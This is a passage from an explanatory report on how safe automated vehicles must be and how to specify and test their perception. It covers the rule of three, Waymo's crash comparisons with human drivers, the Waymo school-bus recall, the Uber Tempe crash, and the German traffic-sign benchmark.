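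Some people had suggested a target such as X% fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest Y% of them. The department replied that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. The safety of human drivers is also uncertain, because it varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the entry test. They apply less to perception, because developers can count errors on recorded scenes before any vehicle is sold, but the draft does not propose a target for perception either.

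### The dispute over average and careful drivers

The simplest argument for using the average driver as the yardstick is that replacing average driving with anything better reduces harm. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving said that automated vehicles should be approved only if they cause less harm overall than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. Engineers now call this positive risk balance. The second aim of the British Act is similar.

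The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, offered three options for how safe an ADS should be: safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Everyone who responded agreed that an ADS should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions' report also records the view that all three standards were too low. In a later government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

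Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and elsewhere that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough, because some road users could still face a higher risk. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 700 vehicle occupants and 300 pedestrians a year. If automated vehicles replaced them and killed 300 occupants and 400 pedestrians a year, total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a third. A perception component could cause this if it detected cars reliably but sometimes missed people in wheelchairs or dark clothes.

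Koopman also objects to excusing individual crashes because total harm is lower. A motorist who carelessly runs over a child gets no credit for years of safe driving, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a company more leniently. Someone who favours positive risk balance can reply that rejecting a technology that saves 300 lives also leads to deaths. But that reply works only if the choice is between this vehicle and no vehicle. Often the manufacturer could fix the fault that endangers pedestrians and keep most of the benefit.

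The British draft partly addresses the objection about road users. Under its sixth principle, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and under another, they should take particular care around those most at risk. "Disproportionate" allows some increase, but the draft does not define how much. It also names groups such as cyclists, children and disabled people without requiring separate results for each. A regulator who looked only at total casualties might never find out that one group was worse off.

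Others worry that the bar is too high. If human driving kills 1,000 people a year and machines take over a tenth of it, they replace driving that would have killed 100 people a year. Machines that are 20% safer would save 20 of those lives a year, so waiting five years for machines that are 80% safer means 100 more deaths. The better machines would then save 80 lives a year, 60 more than the first ones, and make up the loss in less than two years. But if the first machines would have improved just as fast on the road, waiting adds 100 deaths and has no later benefit.

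Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled this choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, releasing cars only 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives over time than waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer. The Department for Transport makes a similar argument against requiring more than the standard of a careful and competent driver. It expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits, and adds that nobody has defined that standard.

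One weakness of the argument is that people have to accept the vehicles. The department cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard above the careful driver could significantly increase public support. A serious crash that any attentive person would have avoided might also set the technology back further than a stricter standard would. The department cannot rely fully on the argument from delay, because taken alone it favours the average driver over the careful one. It chooses the careful driver as a compromise, partly because the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Participants in its public workshops also accepted this benchmark more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

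The careful and competent driver standard has a different drawback for anyone specifying perception, which is that it comes from a law about conduct and does not set a detection rate. A British court trying someone for careless driving decides whether their driving fell below what it would expect of a competent and careful driver on that occasion. It may ask whether they should have seen a particular cyclist, but not what share of cyclists they usually see. People in the department's workshops also found it easier to describe such a driver by behaviour than by outcomes.

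Judging conduct leaves engineers free to combine cameras, maps and cautious driving, but like a test drive, it can miss a perception error that did no harm that day. On the country road, a court could decide that a careful driver would have seen the 60 sign and slowed down. It would have no reason to find out how many such signs careful drivers miss in every 10,000, and without that figure, engineers can't derive a permitted number of misread signs from the requirement to match a careful driver.

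## How much driving it takes to show that a machine matches a human

A manufacturer could test complete automated cars on the road, instead of testing perception separately, and compare their crashes with those of human drivers. But serious crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can drive a long distance without one.

### The rule of three

A car that has read 300 speed-limit signs without a mistake may still have an error rate above zero. If it misread one sign in a thousand on average, it would have about a three in four chance of reading all 300 correctly. Statisticians therefore look for the highest error rate that would still give the car at least a 5% chance of a clean run, since by convention they treat anything less likely as implausible.

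If the car misreads each sign with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of reading all n signs correctly is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n × p ≈ 3. Therefore, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

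If a car makes no errors on 300 signs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1%. If it makes none on the fifty signs of a driving-test route, the bound is about 6%. The 95% means that a car with an error rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors. It is not the probability that this car's error rate is below the bound.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The 43 frames that a camera records of one sign are not 43 independent trials, because mud on the sign could cause errors in all of them. Results from 300 signs in sunshine are also poor evidence of how well the system will recognize signs at dusk.

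### Counting deaths, injuries and crashes

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to whole vehicles, treating each mile as a trial. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles, which an ADS would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

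Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need far less driving:

| Outcome | US human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show the ADS is no worse | Miles to show that an ADS is better, if it is truly 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

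The last column is much larger because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the ADS about 96. Chance alone would typically move the ADS's total up or down by about ten, so a gap of 24 is just large enough for the comparison to succeed about four times in five. An ADS that truly caused 80% fewer deaths would need only about 580 million miles for a better than four-in-five chance of showing that it beat the human rate.

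Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. The smaller figures in the table apply only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers, so a million miles around a quiet suburb would not be enough. Thomas (2016) set out this condition in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replying to an engineer on a mailing list who had worked out that 100 cars could cover the distance for crashes in a year.

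### What an update does to the evidence

All those miles should also come from the same software, so on a strict view every update sets the count back to zero.

In October 2025 NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. If one version of the software ran that whole fleet for eleven weeks, the interval between two Waymo releases that August and November, it would cover 22 million miles. If nobody died, the rule of three would show only that its death rate was below 13.6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twelve times the human rate.

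Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It notes that researchers also pool data on older technologies, often combining automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the fleet has prevented so far, but it provides weaker evidence about new software, which Waymo says it evaluates separately before release.

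But starting from zero is too strict, because most of the software survives an update and developers test the new version before releasing it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who, with colleagues, had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose they are 90% sure that an ADS causes a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and think there is a 10% chance it causes twice as many. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be 99% sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would be only 89% sure after the same miles. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting confidence, which engineers have to justify again after an update.

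### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with the number that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the differences Waymo published between these two numbers, and treat the human crash rate as exact.

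| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They counted the vehicles in each crash, since a collision between two cars adds to both drivers' records. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

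The method comes from peer-reviewed work. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction in crash rates was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, human drivers in Waymo's areas had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. This differs from the national figure of 1.09 deaths because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of people killed, and covers only certain city streets. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about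 six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. An ADS would need to have been in no more than one over the same distance for the difference to be convincing, so a single crash in which a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi could decide the result.

### Who counted, and which roads

Waymo's employees designed this comparison of their own product, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, the insurance-industry study behind the 68% figure quoted earlier. They started with the crash reports that American operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, they had 736 crashes from several companies.

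Many of these were too trivial for a human driver to report. The researchers judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. That left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

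The evidence was much thinner for particular groups. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. Regulators therefore have to wait longer to find out whether an ADS shifts risk onto one group than they would if they looked only at totals.

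Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, which might overstate Waymo's advantage, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Teoh and colleagues did not use the adjustment and still found 81% fewer injury crashes.

Their method has a different weakness, because the operators write the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify 2,450 such reports and compared its answers with the separate data fields on the forms. In 20 of 112 crashes where an airbag had deployed, the written account didn't mention it. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the ADS had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification of the written account matched in only seven. This affects the IIHS result less than it might, since Teoh and colleagues treated any crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, even if the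 description didn't mention it.

The choice of roads matters more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS benchmark that Teoh and colleagues use covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach fits the question better but requires more modelling by the company. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes in the city than its own benchmark and 76% fewer than the IIHS benchmark. For all police-reportable crashes, though, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% there. Neither study could match human and robotaxi driving by time of day, because nobody publishes human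 mileage in that detail.

Robotaxis also drive around empty, with nobody inside to injure. Jang calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes that injured someone, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

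There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on these streets. The evidence doesn't cover other companies, which publish too little mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. It also doesn't provide the comparison with a careful driver that European regulators want. Outsiders still depend on Waymo for its mileage figures, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

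### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began to drive past such buses in autumn 2025, when the company already had a good crash record. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Michigan Public (2025) reported that one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

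NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known problems of this kind until a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car would stop or slow for a school bus, then drive on because the system classified it as blocking the bus.

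In the cases behind the recall, perception seems to have worked. The car yielded to the bus, then wrongly predicted what the bus would do next and planned its own movement accordingly. The perception component might have scored perfectly on a test of recognising school buses, or even extended stop arms.

A later incident did involve perception. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November, but on the morning of 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a bus in Austin that was picking up students. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.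 The car apparently could not determine for itself whether the signals were active, even in clear daylight. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers also did poorly that morning.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

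None of this contradicts the crash statistics. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the original fault, all within about seven weeks. The fleet would have driven some 14 million miles in that time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. The company reported no collisions from the fault, so the fault added nothing to the injury rate. By contrast, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and that counts as one injury crash.

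Even if none of the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, that would be weak evidence that the manoeuvre is safe. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision in each violation could still be as high as about 12%, which is far too high when a child could be hit.

Waymo's earlier mileage had not revealed the fault either. Its system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that exposed it. Other errors have turned up since. A 2026 NHTSA recall notice covers cars that could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, so its future mileage would represent different conditions.

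### Why crash totals set no standard for reading signs

Crash records also arrive late. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026 but covered crashes only through the end of 2024, and Waymo changed its software repeatedly between those dates.

Even after enough miles have been driven, the crash record reflects the performance of the whole vehicle. A car that reads signs poorly may still have few crashes because it keeps its distance, brakes quickly and has a good map. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars passed one speed-limit sign per mile and misread one in a thousand, and that one misreading in 100,000 led to an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, misread signs would have caused about three of the 183 injury crashes. A sign reader ten times better would have prevented two or three of them, too few to detect in the crash record, because chance alone could easily change the total by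 13.

The rule of three is much more useful when each trial is a sign. To show that a component misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 different signs, all read correctly, in conditions like those of the ODD. A fleet can record that many before the car goes on sale. The developer also has to decide whether a sign misread at 60 metres but read correctly at 40 counts as a failure.

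## What counts as a perception error that matters

A developer could turn such a test into a requirement that the perception component misclassify at most 0.01% of the signs it encounters. Two engineers could test the same component against this requirement and reach opposite verdicts unless they agreed on the correct labels and on which misreadings count as failures. Even if they agreed, a dangerous component could pass, because harmless and deadly mistakes count equally toward the percentage.

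### Categories without sharp edges

Engineers calculate the component's error rate by comparing its labels with the "ground truth", usually the labels that people gave to the same images. A speed-limit sign has one correct reading, but someone pushing a bicycle could reasonably count as a pedestrian or a cyclist. For such cases, Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, told labellers to imagine how the human would move one metre. Someone who would walk is a "person", even while pushing a bicycle, and someone who would use a device is a "rider", a class that includes cyclists, skateboarders and wheelchair users.

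The rule makes the labels consistent, but they do not match what a car has to do. At a German zebra crossing, drivers must give way to pedestrians and wheelchair users, but not to people riding bicycles. A component could label every wheelchair user as a rider, correctly under the rule, and a car that treated all riders as cyclists would then fail to stop for wheelchair users. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) points out that other datasets define these classes differently, so 99% accuracy on one dataset may mean something different on another.

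Labellers also make mistakes. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets (*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, 2022). If one label in 200 is wrong, a perfect component scores 99.5%, so the test cannot show whether any component reaches 99.99%.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Misreading a 30 speed limit sign as 80 is more dangerous than misreading it as 20, because the car may speed up past a school instead of annoying the driver behind. The best-known German benchmark for sign recognition counts each mistake as one error. The table below instead weights each mistake by how serious it is. The weights are illustrative, and reading a 30 as a 20 has a weight of 1.

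| Actual sign | Read as 20 | Read as 30 | Read as 80 | Read as stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Stop | 150 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

The direction of a mistake matters. Misreading a 30 speed limit sign as an 80 is ten times as serious as misreading an 80 as a 30. Similarly, Mori and colleagues note that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

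Suppose two classifiers each read 4,000 signs, 1,000 of each kind, and each makes 40 mistakes. Both are 99% accurate.

- Classifier A reads thirty of the 30 signs as 20 and ten of the 80 signs as 30. The total cost is 30 × 1 + 10 × 8 = 110.
- Classifier B reads thirty of the 30 signs as 80 and ten of the stop signs as 30. The total cost is 30 × 80 + 10 × 200 = 4,400.

Classifier B does forty times as much harm. In general, the expected harm per sign is the sum of P(i) × P(j | i) × C(i, j) over all pairs of labels. P(i) is the share of signs on the road that are type i, P(j | i) is the chance that the component reads a type i sign as j, and C(i, j) is the harm that results from that reading.

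Developers can estimate the two probabilities from recorded drives. The severity of each error is harder to estimate, because the harm from reading a 30 as an 80 depends on who is in the street and whether the map has the right limit. Someone also has to decide how many needless slowdowns are as bad as one ignored stop sign, and a manufacturer might choose values that make its own classifier look better. But even rough severity estimates are better than none. They would have to be wrong by a factor of forty before classifier B looked as safe as classifier A.

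### Distance, duration and missed objects

An early mistake does no harm if the component corrects it before the car has to act. On the country road, the car needed about 123 metres to slow gently from 100 km/h to 60. In a town, slowing from 50 to 30 at the same rate takes only 31 metres. A component that reads signs dependably only once they are within 60 metres therefore reads them early enough in the town but too late on the country road.

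Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that a carmaker and its supplier would have to decide whether the classifier must be right about everything within lidar range or about everything more than a certain number of pixels across. Neither requirement works for both roads, because the deadline for classifying a sign correctly depends on the car's speed and on what the sign requires.

How errors are spread across frames matters too. Suppose a component misreads 5% of frames, or 215 frames over 100 signs with 43 frames each. If the errors are spread evenly, each sign has about two, and tracking software can correct them by majority vote. If they all fall on the same five signs, the car misreads those signs throughout its approach. Engineers can distinguish these cases by counting physical signs, called sign instances, instead of images. The per-approach error rate is the share of sign instances a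 vehicle approaches and still misreads when it must act. It would be close to zero in the first case and 5% in the second.

With people and vehicles, a wrong label is often less serious than a missed object, because a car will usually try to avoid any solid object. Mori and colleagues explain that the usual detection scores hide this difference by counting a mislabelled object as a missed one. With signs, a wrong label can be worse than a miss. A car on a 50 km/h road that misses a 30 sign continues at 50, while one that reads the sign as 80 speeds up.

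### Choosing the least risky label

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to account for both cost and distance. Its classifier picks the label with the lowest conditional value at risk (CVaR), rather than the most likely label, as classifiers normally do. CVaR is the average cost of the worst outcomes, which in the paper's tests were the worst 10%.

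The cost table above shows the effect. Suppose a blurred sign has a 92% chance of being an 80 and an 8% chance of being a 30:

| Label chosen | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.08 × 80 = 6.4 | (0.08 × 80 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.10 = 64 |
| 30 | 0.92 × 8 = 7.4 | 8 |

The most likely label is 80, which also has the lower average loss. But choosing 30 gives a lower CVaR, because the worst result is a needless slowdown.

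Liu and colleagues get the probabilities from how a network's scores vary as noise in the image changes. They divide the approach to a sign into six intervals. In each one, they fit a probability distribution to the scores and calculate how likely each label is to score highest. They combine these probabilities with a table of costs in thousands of euros, based on estimates of fines and vehicle damage. They average the risk over all the intervals so far, giving more weight to the later, clearer views. If each interval counts twice as much as the one before, the sixth has just over half the total weight. The car acts once the averaged risk of the best label is no higher than a set limit.

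They tested the method on ten types of German sign, using cropped images with added blur and noise. Without averaging over time, choosing the least risky label led to nearly 20% more correct actions than choosing the most likely one. When an image was poor, the method often chose the roadworks sign, because the car responds to that sign by slowing down and taking care.

The method handles random noise, but it would not catch a consistent mistake. If a sticker makes the network read a 30 as an 80 in every frame, 80 ranks highest every time and its calculated risk is zero. The risk limit is also far too high for a car that passes hundreds of signs a day. Liu and colleagues set it at €10,000 for the worst tenth of outcomes, so a sign that only just met it would have an expected cost of at least €1,000.

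### Classes drawn from traffic law

Mori and colleagues asked which distinctions the law requires a car to make, rather than scoring how bad every confusion would be. They listed what a driver must do about each kind of object under the German road traffic regulations, then merged objects that require the same behaviour, so trees and walls can share a class. They arranged the classes in a tree, where each class has all the duties of the class above it and at least one more. The tree had 39 legal classes on seven levels, and they added others based on how severe or likely a collision would be.

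A component that is unsure between two classes could fall back to a cautious parent class, which the car can treat safely whichever of the two is correct. Mori and colleagues found only four candidates for such a conservative estimate, and they rejected two because a mistake about whether the car is on a motorway or in a built-up area could make its speed badly wrong.

A parent class in the tree is rarely a safe fallback because it usually lacks a duty that applies to the more specific class. In Germany, for example, drivers may pass a bus at a stop only at walking pace if its hazard lights are flashing. A car that had fallen back from "bus" to "vehicle" would not apply this rule. Mori and colleagues conclude that most confusions between legal classes lead directly to a rule violation and are therefore critical. Their tree is more useful for deciding which distinctions to test than for providing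 a fallback when a perception component is uncertain.

The tree leaves out the different types of traffic sign, and it would be hard to find a parent category for speed limits that is safe to assume on every road. A car could treat an unreadable limit as 30 in a town, but suddenly slowing to 30 on a motorway may cause a crash.

### Rules for a sequence of frames

Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider whether a detector classifies an object consistently over time. They write rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within one second" to ordinary logic, so that a program can check a recording against them. One rule requires every new object to get a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. They show a detector breaking this rule in six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, where it labels someone as a cyclist in the first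 two frames and as a pedestrian in the third.

If that rule is too strict, engineers can relax it to require the right class in at least four of every five consecutive frames. A component's accuracy doesn't determine whether it meets this requirement. One that errs in every fifth frame meets it with an accuracy of only 80%, while one that is 99% accurate fails if it misreads the same sign twice within five frames.

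The logic can also describe space. For example, a rule can require the boxes around a car in successive frames to overlap, since a real car does not jump across the road. Checks of this kind need no ground truth, so developers can run them on large numbers of unlabelled recordings. But a component that classifies a 30 sign as an 80 in every frame passes the rule about keeping one class. The rule about four frames in five would catch the mistake only if someone had supplied the correct label.

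### The changing labels in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause but also found serious weaknesses in the automated system.

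The sensors did not miss the woman. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
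| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

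NTSB's figures also give a rough deadline for perception. The system needed a correct prediction by about the time the car was 2.5 seconds away from her. The car was then about 48 metres from her and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits.

The rule that an object must keep its class would have exposed the changing labels. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks. Checking recordings of those drives might have revealed the problem before anyone died. But a steady label might not have saved the woman who was killed, since the system predicted that both vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lane. Even a steady "pedestrian" label might not have been enough, because the software did not account for people crossing there. It could predict a crossing only from the person's movement, and only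 if the label stayed the same.

Uber's system had a fallback class, "other", for objects it could not identify. The software treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A cautious fallback would have allowed for the possibility that an unknown object in the road might move into the car's path.

A cost table for Uber's car would have needed a very high cost for labelling a pedestrian as "other", but only because of how the rest of the system used that label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. The same relabelling would then have done less harm. The costs therefore depend on the design, and engineers have to revise them when they change how the car predicts or plans.

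Uber later ran newer software on the recorded sensor data. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. The simulation included many changes, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from better labelling.

### When there are no labels to test

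Some newer cars use end-to-end models, which might not produce labels at all. Developers train such a model as a whole to turn sensor data into steering commands or a planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the British company Wayve trained a single model for the entire driving task and that Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that separate modules had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

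ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a fault, suggests breaking down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to do this. A pure end-to-end model adds to the problem because it may have no perception component to set a target for. If no part of the car ever outputs "60", engineers cannot count how often it reads a 60 speed limit sign as an 80.

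Many end-to-end systems are not pure, however. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, distinguish monolithic models from modular ones, whose parts are trained together but have explicit connections. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes obstacle detections from TransFuser++, an end-to-end model whose designers did not intend it to connect to other modules. Engineers can set requirements for such outputs much as they would for an ordinary perception component.

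The car may not use those outputs the way engineers expect. A model could correctly output "60" and still choose its speed by copying the traffic ahead. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe action.

Developers can also check the model's plan before the car carries it out. Waymo, which argues that a pure end-to-end model is too hard to understand, has a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. In tests on unusual scenes, the guard reduced critical collisions by up to 53% without lowering the overall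 driving score, and engineers could trace every intervention to a written rule.

But a checker needs perception too. It can reject a plan to drive at 80 in a 60 zone only if it has the correct speed limit. The guard in that study gets its information from the driving network, so if the network misread the sign, the guard would approve the plan. The requirement for reading signs then applies to whatever supplies the checker with the limit, preferably a separate sign reader or a map. Guan and colleagues add that a checker that is too strict can leave the car stuck, while one that is too lenient achieves little. They want developers to report how often the checker intervenes.

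Other requirements can apply before or after the model runs. Kou and colleagues trace hazards to the training data, where an incomplete choice of scenes can leave a model unprepared for real roads. A developer could therefore require the data to include a minimum number of speed-limit signs at dusk. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) instead seeks to prove limits that directly link the camera's input to the car's steering, including in conditions nobody has driven in.

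For speed limits, engineers could edit a recorded scene, changing only the 60 sign to show 80, and see whether the planned speed changes. Guan and colleagues note that such edits can reveal when a model relies on the wrong clues, but are hard to produce in large numbers and hard to validate. The requirement could then apply to the planned speed instead of the sign's label, so that the car must plan to pass a 60 sign at no more than 60. A plan to pass it at 62 would count as a much smaller error than a plan to pass it at 80.

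## What the German traffic-sign benchmark measured

In 2011, researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen held a competition called the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the best-known comparison of people and machines at reading traffic signs. A group of neural networks scored higher than the human test subjects. However, the scoring treated every mistake as equally serious, so the result does not show that the networks read signs well enough for driving, as people do.

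### Ten hours of video, 43 kinds of sign

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built the test from about ten hours of video, which they recorded in daylight on German roads in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). From this video they labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 sign instances, covering 70 types.

The benchmark excludes every sign with fewer than 30 images, and every type with fewer than nine signs. For each remaining sign it keeps 30 evenly spaced images, because a car passing a stop sign slowly records hundreds of nearly identical images. That left 51,840 images of about 1,728 signs, covering 43 types. Each image shows one sign with a narrow margin around it. The smallest are 15 pixels across and the largest over 200.

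This selection made the test easier than real driving. It excluded signs with fewer than 30 images, which at 25 frames a second were in view for less than 1.2 seconds, perhaps because a lorry hid them until the last moment. It also excluded the 27 rare types of sign, which a network has the least chance to learn. In all, it removed more than a quarter of the signs the researchers had labelled.

Competitors trained their software on about three quarters of the images, and the other 12,630 formed the test set. All 30 images of each sign went into the same set, so that the software couldn't score well by remembering signs from training. The organisers also shuffled the test images to hide which ones showed the same sign.

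### Two tests of people, and the winning networks

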